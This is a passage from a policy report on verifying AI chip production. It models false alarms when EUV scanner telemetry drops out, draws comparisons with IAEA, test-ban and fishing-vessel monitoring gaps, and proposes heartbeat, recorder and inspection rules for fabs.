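At 72 hours, the first term is about 0.000006 and the second about 0.0274. About 2.74% of outages therefore last longer than three days, and 2.74% of 1,256 is between 34 and 35. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

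| Threshold | False alarms a year from short outages | From long outages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,010 | 62 | 1,072 |
| 24 hours | 22 | 51 | 73 |
| 72 hours | Fewer than 0.01 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| 1 week | Almost none | 15.5 | 15.5 |

With a one-hour threshold, the verifier would have about three false alarms a day, nearly all from brief faults. A one-day threshold would remove most of them. Beyond one day, the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the 63 or so long outages a year. These are one outage in 20, but with a 72-hour threshold they would cause practically all the false alarms.

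The average outage across both groups lasts 11.7 hours. If all 1,256 outages came from a single exponential distribution with that average, fewer than three a year would last beyond 72 hours, instead of 34 or 35. A verifier who knew only the average could therefore underestimate the number of false alarms by a factor of about 13.

The assumed averages are plausible. Meza et al. found that Facebook's edge nodes in Asia, where many advanced fabs are, averaged 2,352 hours between failures and 11 hours to recover. That is 3.7 failures a year, close to the assumed four, and the average outage length is also close to the one assumed. There is no similar evidence for the assumed split between short and long outages, which matters more than the averages.

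### How many alarms would be real

Whether 34 or 35 false alarms a year is too many depends on how often someone cuts a link to hide something. If this happens once a year among the 314 scanners, and the cut always lasts longer than 72 hours, the verifier gets one real alarm and 34.5 false ones a year, so about 3% of its alarms are real. If it happens once a decade, about 0.3% are real, and inspectors would look into roughly 345 innocent outages for each deliberate cut.

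This applies Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after evidence for it appears. The rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true divided by its probability if the suspicion is false.

With 314 scanners, there are 16,328 scanner-weeks (one scanner for one week) in a 52-week year, and a deliberate cut is assumed to begin in one of them. An honest scanner has an outage that triggers the 72-hour alarm in about 0.21% of weeks. A deliberate cut longer than 72 hours always triggers it. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.0021, so the alarm is about 470 times as likely with such a cut as with an honest scanner.

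An alarm is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of cheating by about 470. But those odds were only about 1 in 16,000 before the alarm, so they rise to about 1 in 34. A verifier can be right to investigate every alarm, even though it should expect almost every investigation to find no cheating.

That would be hard to sustain politically. A fab that has had five inspections over five broken cables will object to the sixth. Inspectors who have heard 100 innocent explanations in a row may accept the next one too easily, which a cheating fab would count on.

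### When a whole site goes silent

The calculation so far treats each scanner's outages as separate events, but many causes, such as the Kiryat Gat explosion or a failed gateway, affect a whole site.

Suppose the 314 scanners stand at 20 sites, and every honest outage affects all the scanners at a site. Twenty is a reasonable round number because *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) includes an ASML map of 19 existing or planned locations for EUV scanners, some of which cover several sites. Suppose also that each site has four outages a year, with the same mix of durations. A 72-hour threshold would then produce 20 × 4 × 2.7%, or about 2.2, false alarms a year. If there were one deliberate cut a year, 31% of alarms would be real, compared with about 4% if there were one a decade.

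The scanners are silent for as many hours as before. The improvement comes only from the verifier treating about 16 scanners that stop together as one event and investigating it once, instead of following up each scanner separately.

The benefit also shrinks quickly if some outages affect only one machine. Suppose each scanner has two site-wide outages a year and two that affect it alone. The site-wide outages cause about 1 false alarm a year, but the individual ones cause about 17, and only 5% of alarms are real. Scanners break down and are moved one at a time, so the 31% figure is close to a best case for these durations.

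Outages can also cluster in time. *Second fire in less than two weeks* (Tsai, 2026) describes two fires in quick succession at SK Hynix's Cheongju campus, the second of which led thousands of workers to evacuate. An earthquake can hit several fabs within seconds. Clustering does not change the average number of alarms, but inspectors might have a quiet year followed by a week with more alarms than they can handle.

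A publicly known disaster makes an outage easier to explain, but it also makes cheating easier to hide. After an earthquake, a fab could restart its scanners on the second day and leave the link down for another week. The verifier would know why the link had failed but not whether the scanners were still idle. A cheater could also imitate a common fault by cutting off a whole site, which would let about 16 scanners run unseen at once.

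### Other assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time. The threshold stays at 72 hours, outages affect single machines, and there is one deliberate cut a year.

| Change | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 2.8% |
| Short outages average 12 hours, not 6 | 37.4 | 2.6% |
| Long outages average 240 hours, not 120 | 46.5 | 2.1% |
| Eight outages per machine a year, not four | 69 | 1.4% |
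| Long outages are 1% of the total, not 5% | 6.9 | 13% |
| Durations follow Facebook's recovery times | 116 | 0.9% |

Doubling the length of the short outages barely changes the number of false alarms, because few of them reach three days even then. Making long outages one-fifth as common removes four-fifths of the false alarms. A fab or supplier that wanted a more useful alarm would therefore gain more from shortening the few long outages than from preventing the many short ones.

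The last row uses a curve that Meza et al. fitted to the average recovery times of Facebook's edge nodes. The calculation assumes that outage lengths at each node follow an exponential distribution with that node's average as its mean, and that nodes with slow repairs fail as often as the others. About 9% of outages would then last longer than 72 hours, more than three times the share in the main example. Scanner connections may recover faster than Facebook's worst sites, but this result is a reason not to treat 34 or 35 as a cautious upper estimate.

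The exponential distribution probably also makes very long outages too rare. In the main example, an outage of eight weeks would happen less than once in a thousand years across all 314 scanners. After the Novara fire, a plant took that long to restart even partially, and a relocation could easily take as long. If such outages are more common than in the example, raising the threshold from three days to a week would remove fewer false alarms than the first table shows.

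If a verifier watched 5,000 ASML machines, roughly the number in customers' fabs, and their outages were like those in the main example, a 72-hour threshold would cause about 550 false alarms a year, or three every two days.

### What a cheater could do before the alarm

A longer threshold reduces false alarms but gives a cheater more time. A scanner exposure is one pass of a wafer through the machine to print one layer. At an assumed 200 exposures an hour, a scanner could make 14,400 in 72 silent hours. If a chip needs 15 EUV layers, that is enough for the EUV work on 960 wafers, although finishing those wafers would take months and many other machines.

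The rate of 200 wafers an hour is realistic for a new machine at full speed. The NXE:3800E, a current EUV model, could process 195 an hour at launch, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and Maas and colleagues give ASML's specification as at least 220. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) reports a rate of 175 for the high-NA EXE:5200B.

Scanners rarely keep up their rated speed for days. The slides by Maas and colleagues give a record of just over 3,000 wafers in one day, on a model rated at 160 an hour. That is about 125 an hour, or about 9,000 exposures in 72 hours. In 2022, 51 EUV scanners exposed more than half a million wafers each, and a machine exposing exactly half a million a year would expose about 4,100 in three days. The figure of 14,400 is therefore what a fast scanner could do if its owner prepared well and nothing went wrong.

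At the assumed rate of 200 an hour, a one-day threshold allows 4,800 exposures before the alarm and causes 73 false alarms a year. A one-week threshold allows 33,600 and causes 15 or 16. Each extra day of waiting prevents fewer false alarms than the last. Raising the threshold from one hour to one day removes about 1,000 a year, while raising it from three days to a week removes only 19. An outage that has lasted three days almost certainly belongs to the long group, and under the exponential assumption it will last another five days on average. To get down to one false alarm a year, the verifier would have to wait about three weeks, which would allow roughly 99,000 exposures.

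These totals also leave out the time between the alarm and an inspector's arrival. If travel to the fab takes a day and arranging entry takes another, then with a 72-hour threshold the inspector would arrive five days after the connection was lost, enough time for 24,000 exposures.

A cheater who knows that the alarm triggers only when an outage passes 72 hours can avoid it by reconnecting just before then. Four outages of 71 hours each would hide up to 56,800 exposures a year on one scanner. The number of outages would look normal, but their length would be unusual, since honest outages of almost three days are rare in the example. The 3% figure above rests on the assumption that cheaters don't try this.

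### A scanner that never sends data

Bayes' rule also shows why silence from a permanently disconnected scanner is no reason for alarm. The scanner is certain to be silent whether its owner is keeping the agreement or breaking it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of cheating don't change. A verifier who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the owner is cheating should still think so after a year of silence.

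Scanners with an episodic connection are almost as uninformative, since weeks without data are normal for them.

The decision to disconnect could itself be evidence of cheating. Suppose 40% of owners who plan to cheat would isolate their scanners, compared with 20% of honest owners. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and a verifier who put the chance of cheating at 5% would raise it to about 9.5%. The verifier should make this update only once, on learning of the decision, because further silence adds no evidence. The real ratio may be closer to 1, because honest makers of advanced chips have strong reasons to isolate their machines. It would be exactly 1 if export controls had forced every owner in a country to disconnect.

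Disconnected scanners can also make an alarm system look better than it is. If 100 of the 314 scanners were permanently offline, false alarms at 72 hours would fall from about 34 to 23 a year, but only because the verifier was no longer watching almost a third of the machines. A cheater would choose one of those machines.

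## What nuclear and fishing monitors do when a signal stops

Nuclear inspectors, the organisation that watches for nuclear tests, and researchers who track fishing boats have had to work out whether a signal stopped because of a fault or because someone stopped it. They usually had other evidence, but a verifier of chip production would lack much of it.

### Records that survive a broken link

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Countries accept these checks, called safeguards, in binding agreements. In 2023, the IAEA received data remotely from 165 facilities and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. Its inspectors also carried out 3,136 verifications in person, so remote data did not replace visits. These figures do not show how often remote data was interrupted. Smartt's *Remote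 Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards* lists reliable power and communications among the challenges of remote transmission, along with some countries' reluctance to allow it.

Monitoring can continue when a link breaks because the instruments keep their own records. An unattended radiation detector logs its readings on a computer inside a cabinet designed to reveal tampering. The IAEA can fetch the log over a network or leave it there until an inspector collects it. Cameras take still pictures instead of continuous film, which saves battery power. Software then checks the pictures for movement, and inspectors compare them with the activities the site reported, as the IAEA explains. Some electronic seals also regularly report their condition and send a separate warning if someone opens them.

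When only the link fails, an inspector can collect the missing data at the next visit. The data is lost for good only if the instrument or its storage also fails, or if someone removes or destroys either one.

Inspectors use these records to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken account that lets them vouch for what happened between visits. The IAEA also sets targets for how often to check nuclear material. For highly enriched uranium, the closest to weapons use, the normal interval is a month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA (2026) notes that the longer it goes without verifying a country's stocks, the greater the risk that it cannot give assurance about them. A long gap therefore weakens its conclusions even when the cause is innocent.

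### Iran's cameras

Iran has had a safeguards agreement since 1974. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), it also accepted extra monitoring and limits on its nuclear programme. The US left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later.

In February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop the extra monitoring on the 23rd, following a law passed by its parliament. Two days before then, the two sides agreed on a temporary arrangement of up to three months, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The cameras and instruments would keep recording, but the recordings would stay in Iran. The Arms Control Association notes that the annex listing the activities was not public. The two sides later extended the arrangement, and by September they had agreed that inspectors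 would replace the storage media and leave the used media in Iran under joint seals.

The arrangement preserved the data but delayed the IAEA's access to it. The agency could service the equipment every three months, but it could review the recordings and recover its continuity of knowledge only if Iran returned to the deal.

The plan depended on every instrument continuing to work. In June 2021, an incident damaged some of the monitoring equipment and caused a loss of data at a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The gap in monitoring lasted six months because Iran did not let the IAEA install replacement cameras until December. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the IAEA could not rule out production at Karaj during that time.

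On 8 June 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it would remove the JCPOA equipment, including 27 cameras. Around 40 other cameras under the older safeguards agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks, but that after that it would need much stricter measures.

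Iran did not restore the monitoring. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency has permanently lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, some of their components, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The agency had earlier gone more than 15 months without seeing the recordings and still hoped to recover most of what it had missed. Once recording stopped, it had about a month before it could no longer do so. An inspector who returns years later can count the centrifuges Iran presents, but has no record showing whether Iran made others.

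Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the US later joined in. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The agency then lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium as well. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had missed about 17 monthly checks of this material.

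Inspectors regained some access, but not to the bombed sites. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its board in November 2025 that inspectors had visited many undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). Associated Press reported a year later that they had visited only the Bushehr power plant since June 2025, which conflicts with Grossi's statement. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was the only site they inspected in the latest quarter.

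Satellite pictures supplied only part of the missing information. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The pictures could not show what the vehicles carried, so the agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the 2025 attacks.

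In most of these cases, the IAEA knew why its information had stopped, because Iran announced its decisions in letters. The dispute is about who is to blame. At the November 2026 board meeting, the US, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim of the attacks, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also told the agency it was worried about confidentiality, because the US had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. A chipmaker might similarly worry about what happens to its telemetry.

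In January 2026, the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it could not rule out that uranium had been diverted. By June, it was calling its long lack of access itself a matter of "proliferation concern" and of compliance with the safeguards agreement. It has not treated the missing information as proof of diversion, and nobody has established what happened to the uranium.

### The Russian stations that went silent in 2019

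The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a network of more than 300 stations to detect nuclear explosions. Some detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans or low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles from the air. The stations send their data to Vienna, but their host countries operate them.

Under the technical requirements, radionuclide stations must provide data at least 95% of the time and be down for no more than seven days in a row. The CTBTO has limited means of enforcing these requirements because the treaty has not entered into force. When a station's data stops, CTBTO staff contact its operators.

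On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. Russian officials said it happened during a rocket test involving "isotope power sources". Outside experts suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

Two days later, the two nearest radionuclide stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data (Gordon 2019, *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast*). The CTBTO contacted them immediately, and the operators blamed "communication and network issues", according to The Fiji Times. Two more stations went silent in the days after the explosion. By 20 August, two of the four were sending data again, according to RFE/RL. Bushuev and Lasica (2019, *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*) put the number of silent stations at five. Russia has six radionuclide stations according to RFE/RL,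 but seven according to Webb (2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*).

The timing made analysts suspicious. A CTBTO simulation showed that a plume from the explosion could have reached Dubna on 10 August and Kirov on 11 August, according to Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019). The data therefore stopped just as it might have shown traces of the explosion. Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) reports that analysts also suspected tampering because Russia operates the stations.

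The number of silent stations also seemed too high for chance. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019), a guest post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, calls the Russian explanation vague. If each of seven stations is down 5% of the time and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least four are down at a given moment is about 1 in 5,200. If each is down 10% of the time, the chance is about 1 in 370.

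These odds count against four separate breakdowns but not against the operators' explanation, because one network fault could stop several stations at once. The stations' locations don't settle the matter either. Bilibino, which the University of Vienna (2019) lists among the silent stations, is in Russia's far east, thousands of kilometres from Nyonoksa, so the plume could not have reached it as quickly as it could reach Dubna. A shared fault would explain why such distant stations went silent together, but so would an order to shut down every station that the plume might eventually reach.

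By 10 August, four international stations had detected an event that coincided with the explosion, according to The Moscow Times (2019). They had presumably picked up shock or sound waves, which travel much faster than a plume. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, told reporters that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data.

Lewis's argument applies better to the fact of an explosion than to its cause. Shock waves can show when and where something exploded, while radioactive particles can help show whether a reactor was involved. Missing data from the nearest stations could therefore have hidden evidence of the cause, even though the explosion itself was known. The public evidence does not show whether the outages were deliberate.

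### Fishing boats that switch off their signals

Many ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts the ship's identity and position so that other ships can avoid it. Satellites and stations on land also receive these messages. International rules require AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more, according to *Detecting suspicious activities at sea* (2018). But Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, note that the rules for fishing boats vary by country, region and vessel size, and do not always require a boat to keep its transponder on, so a deliberate gap in the signal can be legal.

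Welch and colleagues set out to find deliberate gaps among 3.7 billion AIS messages that fishing boats sent between 2017 and 2019. They first removed the gaps that were hardest to interpret, keeping only those that met three conditions:

- The boat was more than 50 nautical miles from shore. Closer in, crowded waters cause interference, and signals can drop out as a boat moves from land-based to satellite reception.
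- The gap lasted at least 12 hours. Over shorter periods, the number of satellites overhead varies too much.
- Satellites normally received more than 10 positions a day from each vessel in that area.

They then checked whether satellites had received at least 14 position messages from the boat in the 12 hours before the gap. If a boat's signal had been received often in an area of good reception and then stopped for half a day, poor reception probably wasn't the cause.

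This method found 55,368 suspected cases involving 5,269 vessels from 101 flag states. More than 40% of the fishing boats in these waters had at least one. The gaps hid up to 6% of the boats' activity, or more than 4.9 million hours. If no gap is counted for more than two weeks, the share falls to 3.2%.

The researchers checked their results against gaps that another satellite company, exactEarth, had labelled. The method wrongly flagged as deliberate 3.7% of the gaps that exactEarth had not labelled deliberate. Of all the gaps it flagged, 86% were labelled deliberate. If that second figure holds for the full dataset, nearly 8,000 of the 55,368 cases were not deliberate. The labels were exactEarth's own judgement, so some of them may also be wrong.

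The researchers chose a method that would make few false accusations, which meant missing many real cases. It scored 0.739 overall on an accuracy scale that gives extra weight to avoiding false accusations, which implies that it caught only about half of the labelled deliberate gaps.

The 86% figure also depends on how common deliberate gaps are. The published error rates imply that about a third of the gaps in the test set were deliberate. The earlier scanner example had 1,256 honest outages a year and one deliberate cut. A method with the same error rates would flag about 47 of the honest outages and have roughly an even chance of catching the deliberate cut.

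Even if a crew did switch off its transponder, it did not necessarily break the law. Some patterns do point to illegal fishing. Gaps were common near the edges of foreign fishing zones and near refrigerated cargo ships, which can take illegal catches from boats at sea. The *Oyang 77* stopped transmitting nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught it, and the authorities charged it with fishing there illegally. But tuna boats also stopped transmitting in waters with many pirate attacks, and trawlers did so in rich fishing grounds, probably to hide their locations from competitors.

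One boat switched off its main transponder but left the one on its fishing gear broadcasting. The second signal showed the boat meeting a cargo ship, and the boat's flag country confirmed that the boat had transferred its catch. Both vessels had permission to make such transfers in the region, so what looked like an attempt to hide a crime may have been lawful.

Later studies use the same basic approach. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (2024) applies the method to a single region. *A Hybrid Framework for Maritime Surveillance* (2024) warns that researchers need to know where interference and bad weather disrupt signals, because a gap there can look deliberate. It also describes systems that compare AIS with radar, which can detect ships that aren't transmitting.

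### When a government's tracking unit fails

Governments also require many fishing boats to carry a vessel monitoring system (VMS), which reports to the authorities but not to other ships. Welch and colleagues note that boats cannot legally switch off VMS, unlike AIS. US authorities could still follow trawlers off Alaska through VMS when they turned off AIS, which is one reason the researchers think these crews were hiding from competitors rather than the government.

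VMS rules also specify what a captain must do when the equipment breaks. Under the European Union's 2011 rules, the captain had to report the boat's position by other means every four hours. Once in port, the boat could not leave until the authorities were satisfied that the unit worked. The commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific also requires manual reports, and a boat whose unit stays broken for too long must stop fishing and return to port.

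These rules discourage long outages without requiring anyone to prove that they were deliberate. A captain whose unit breaks can keep fishing for a while by sending position reports by hand, but cannot use the broken unit as an excuse indefinitely. Because those reports can be false, the authorities still need patrols, observers or checks in port.

### How scanners differ

The table compares these systems with lithography scanners. The row for scanners describes the present maintenance link, not a future agreement.

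| System | Number of units | Duty to transmit | Independent evidence | Access for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA monitoring | 165 facilities sending data and 1,376 cameras in 2023 | Binding safeguards agreements, sometimes with voluntary additions | Seals, material measurements and satellite pictures | A legal right to inspect, which a country can still obstruct |
| Test-ban monitoring | More than 300 stations, six or seven of them Russian radionuclide stations | Limited while the treaty is not in force | Stations in other countries | No on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force |
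| Fishing boats | 5,269 vessels with suspected deliberate AIS gaps | Varies for AIS, strict for VMS | Radar, patrols and other transponders | Boarding at sea and checks in port |
| Scanners | 314 EUV machines and more than 5,000 ASML machines in all | None towards a verifier, and the fab can close the link | Service visits and parts orders | ASML's engineers, where the fab and the law allow them |

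The IAEA needs the most similar kind of evidence, because it also tries to establish what happened inside a closed building. But it chooses and seals its own instruments, while a scanner's telemetry comes from a machine that the fab operates and ASML programmed. The IAEA can also measure uranium again after a gap in monitoring, if the country makes it available. Chips made during a gap soon leave the fab and may end up in data centres around the world. Inspectors might find some of them there, but could not easily tell which scanner had printed them or when.

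Test-ban monitoring stations in several countries can detect a nuclear explosion because it sends waves through the ground and air. Exposing a wafer produces no comparable signal outside the fab, so if a scanner's telemetry stops, scanners in neighbouring countries cannot show whether it is still printing.

There are far more fishing boats than EUV scanners, and their many AIS gaps gave Welch and colleagues a large sample to study. No comparable public data exist for scanners, so a verifier would have little material for testing such a method. A boat's position also offers clues, since a captain who stops transmitting beside a foreign fishing zone may be about to enter it, whereas a scanner stays in the same room whether or not its owner is cheating.

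## How a lost connection could be made a usable alarm

Today, a fab can close the link at any time, so an outage breaks no rule and usually has an innocent cause. An agreement could make a lost connection a usable alarm by requiring fabs to keep a signal running and specifying in advance what happens when it stops.

### What published proposals would do at a fab

The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would have an international body monitor AI chip production, from fabrication to packaging and assembly. They suggest including key inputs such as EUV scanners from the start. But their article on chip production leaves the monitoring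 methods to an unwritten annex, so it doesn't settle whether a scanner must stay connected or how long it may be offline. It does require AI chip production to halt where monitoring isn't feasible, until the body accepts new measures, and on a strict reading this could mean that a broken cable stops a fab.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues focus on data centres, but two problems they discuss also apply to fabs. The first is delay, since a verifier generally wants to check data soon after the event, while the inspected party may prefer to hold the data back for a time to protect its secrets. They also consider it unclear how anyone could reliably verify an air-gapped facility.

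Other proposals depend more on people and records than on a network. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists fab inspections, for example to check that a fab stays below a maximum number of chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes finding new fabs by watching the supply chain for lithography equipment, then counting chips on their production lines. None of these methods needs a live link to a scanner, so losing the link would not interrupt them.

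*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a hypothetical scheme that includes accounts of chipmaking machines, inspections for undeclared ones and "in-line instrumentation", which presumably means sensors in the production line. If those sensors reported remotely, the scheme would need a rule for outages, but the outline does not include one.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals. Three include fab inspections, six track chip production and two would cap it. None of the paper's categories covers remote monitoring of chipmaking machines, although Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking the machines as well as the chips would strengthen controls on fabs.

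None of these works sets out a rule for scanners that lose contact, so the rule below comes from this report's own analysis. Its deadlines and quantities are illustrative.

### From a duty to connect to an inspection

The rule must first require scanners to stay connected, because a verifier learns nothing from a scanner's silence if silence is normal. This requirement would cover every scanner on a register that governments keep up to date. (Scher and colleagues would have governments update their registers of large AI chip clusters at least every 90 days.) A scanner could then no longer be silent innocently because it has no connection or connects only occasionally. The fab would lose the right to isolate a machine completely, which many chipmakers value, so the requirement should cover as little data as possible. It need not include ASML's maintenance link.

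Inspectors would then visit each scanner once and record a baseline: its serial number, location, hardware, lifetime count of exposed wafers and usual pattern of interruptions. The verifier could ignore a scanner that restarts every Sunday night, but follow up if one that had never been silent for more than an hour stayed silent for longer. The visit would take up some production time and reveal how reliable the machine is. A fab that planned to cheat might make its connection unreliable during the baseline period so that later gaps looked normal, so the verifier could refuse any baseline much worse than those of similar machines elsewhere.

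Fabs should give advance notice of planned work. Scher and colleagues require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the same period would suit moving or upgrading a scanner or changing the fab's network. This would account for some of the longest innocent outages, since a move can take months. Giving notice would be little extra work for a fab that had already planned the job with ASML, but urgent repairs would need an exception. Because a cheater can also give notice, inspectors should seal the scanner's power supply or watch the machine leave if a planned outage will last more than a few days.

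The signal that has to keep arriving could be a heartbeat, a small, regular message showing only that a device is present and working. ASML's present link carries far more, including the log downloads, screen control and commands that Gerhardt lists. A separate device attached to the scanner, with its own battery, could send the heartbeat by another route, such as a mobile network. Each message might contain the device's number, a counter, the time and a digital signature that only that device can produce. A 200-byte message every ten minutes would add up to less than 30 kilobytes a day. The heartbeat would continue during scanner repairs, secureWISE outages and IT failures at ASML, so none of these would set off the alarm.

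The fab would have to accept an outside device beside one of its most valuable machines and trust that its messages carried no hidden information. Harack and colleagues describe how a data centre operator might smuggle out information in the least significant digits of outputs such as timestamps. A dishonest verifier could try the same with a heartbeat. The fab could protect itself by reading every message at its gateway, requiring times in whole minutes and choosing a signature method that allows only one valid signature per message.

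A heartbeat shows that the device has power but not what the scanner is doing, so the device would also count the wafers exposed each hour, store the counts, and send any the verifier had not received when the link returned. A year of hourly counts is only 8,760 numbers. Nuclear inspectors already rely on instruments that keep recording when a link breaks. Then a cut cable or a closed firewall would delay the verifier's information but not destroy it.

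Hourly counts reveal the fab's output. To limit this, the record could stay in the fab while each heartbeat carried a cryptographic commitment, a technique that Harack and colleagues propose for data centres. A commitment is a short code calculated from the record. Nobody can work out the record from the code, but the code no longer matches if anyone changes the record. In a dispute, the fab would open the record and inspectors would compare it with the codes they had received. The codes protect only entries made before the link failed. For entries made during the outage, the verifier would depend on the seals on the device and the secret key inside it.

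After 24 hours without a heartbeat signal, the fab would have another 48 hours to name the cause and supply evidence, such as a fault report from its telecoms company. Until the signal returned, its staff would send the counter readings by hand, much as fishing captains report their positions when a tracking unit breaks. An earthquake or a fault that hit six chipmakers at once would be easy to confirm. The main drawback is that a fab in the middle of a cyberattack may not want to tell a foreign body about it.

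Inspectors would go to the fab if they had no adequate explanation after 72 hours, or if the record came back with hours missing. They would examine the device's seals, read the scanner's own counter and compare the machine with its baseline. They should also choose which machines to see and check the serial numbers themselves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) warns that companies can forge on-site inspections, and cites the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. An inspection would disrupt the fab's production and expose its secrets more than any other step, so the earlier steps need to resolve most outages that have innocent causes.

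In the earlier example, the 314 scanners had 34 or 35 honest outages a year lasting more than 72 hours. The table applies the steps to these outages, using invented percentages.

| Step | Assumption | Honest outages left to inspect each year |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | None | 34.5 |
| Advance notice | Covers 40% of them | 20.7 |
| Separate heartbeat | Keeps arriving in half of the rest | 10.3 |
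| Local record | Comes back complete in 80% of the rest | 2.1 |

If there were also one deliberate cut a year and it always led to an inspection, about a third of inspections would find a violation, compared with about 3% for the alarm alone. If each step removed only half as large a share of honest outages, 12 would remain and about 7% of inspections would find a violation. Both results assume that a cheater can't avoid inspection by giving false notice or tampering with the record, so the seals matter more than the exact deadlines.

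### Fabs that keep their air gap

Some chipmakers would refuse even a heartbeat over an ordinary connection but might accept a one-way link, which has a light source at the fab's end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other. Data can leave the fab through the link but can't enter, which keeps out malware and shutdown commands. Secrets could still leave, so the fab would need to restrict messages to a fixed format. The receiver also can't request a lost message again, so the device would have to send each one several times. The verifier would notice a problem within minutes or hours.

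A sealed recorder would preserve the air gap completely. It would store the hourly counts, and inspectors would collect its memory or read it inside the fab, perhaps every 90 days. Nothing would leave the site without the fab seeing it first. But the verifier might learn of a violation up to 90 days late. A scanner that makes half a million wafer exposures a year would make about 123,000 in that time, enough for the EUV work on 8,200 wafers with 15 EUV layers each. However, finishing a wafer can take up to six months, so many of these wafers might still be in the fab when the inspectors arrived.

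Without a data link, the fastest method is to keep inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent, since it places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. An inspector who saw a scanner running when it should be idle could report it the same day. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for holidays, so 20 sites would need around 100. Resident inspectors would see much more than a recorder does, including screens, visitors and working methods. To limit this, a fab could confine them to a separate room with a display of each scanner's status, similar to the rooms some fabs already give equipment vendors. The inspectors would then have to trust the display.

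Harack and colleagues' doubts about air gaps concern data centres, where a verifier needs to know what the chips are computing. A verifier may only need to know how many wafers a scanner exposed, so an isolated scanner should be easier to verify than an isolated data centre.

### How much silence to allow

An agreement would probably also allow for faults, as the technical requirements for nuclear-test monitoring stations do. Even a 2% downtime allowance would let each machine stop reporting for 7.3 days a year, which adds up to about 6.3 machine-years across 314 machines.

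For a scanner that makes half a million wafer exposures a year, 2% is 10,000 exposures, enough for the EUV work on 667 wafers. If each wafer yields 50 working AI chips, one scanner's allowance could cover about 33,000 chips. Scher and colleagues would prohibit unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. The allowances of all 314 scanners together could cover about 10 million chips, half of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten say exist worldwide. Scanners alone could not produce these chips, which would also need DUV layers, memory and packaging, but 2% is still too much to leave unexamined.

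The 2% allowance is also poorly suited to honestly run scanners. In the earlier example, an average scanner is silent for about 47 hours a year, roughly a quarter of the 175 hours allowed. But the example also assumed about 63 long outages a year across all the scanners, lasting 120 hours on average. About 23% of these outages would last more than 175 hours, so around 15 honestly run scanners a year would break the limit because of a single outage.

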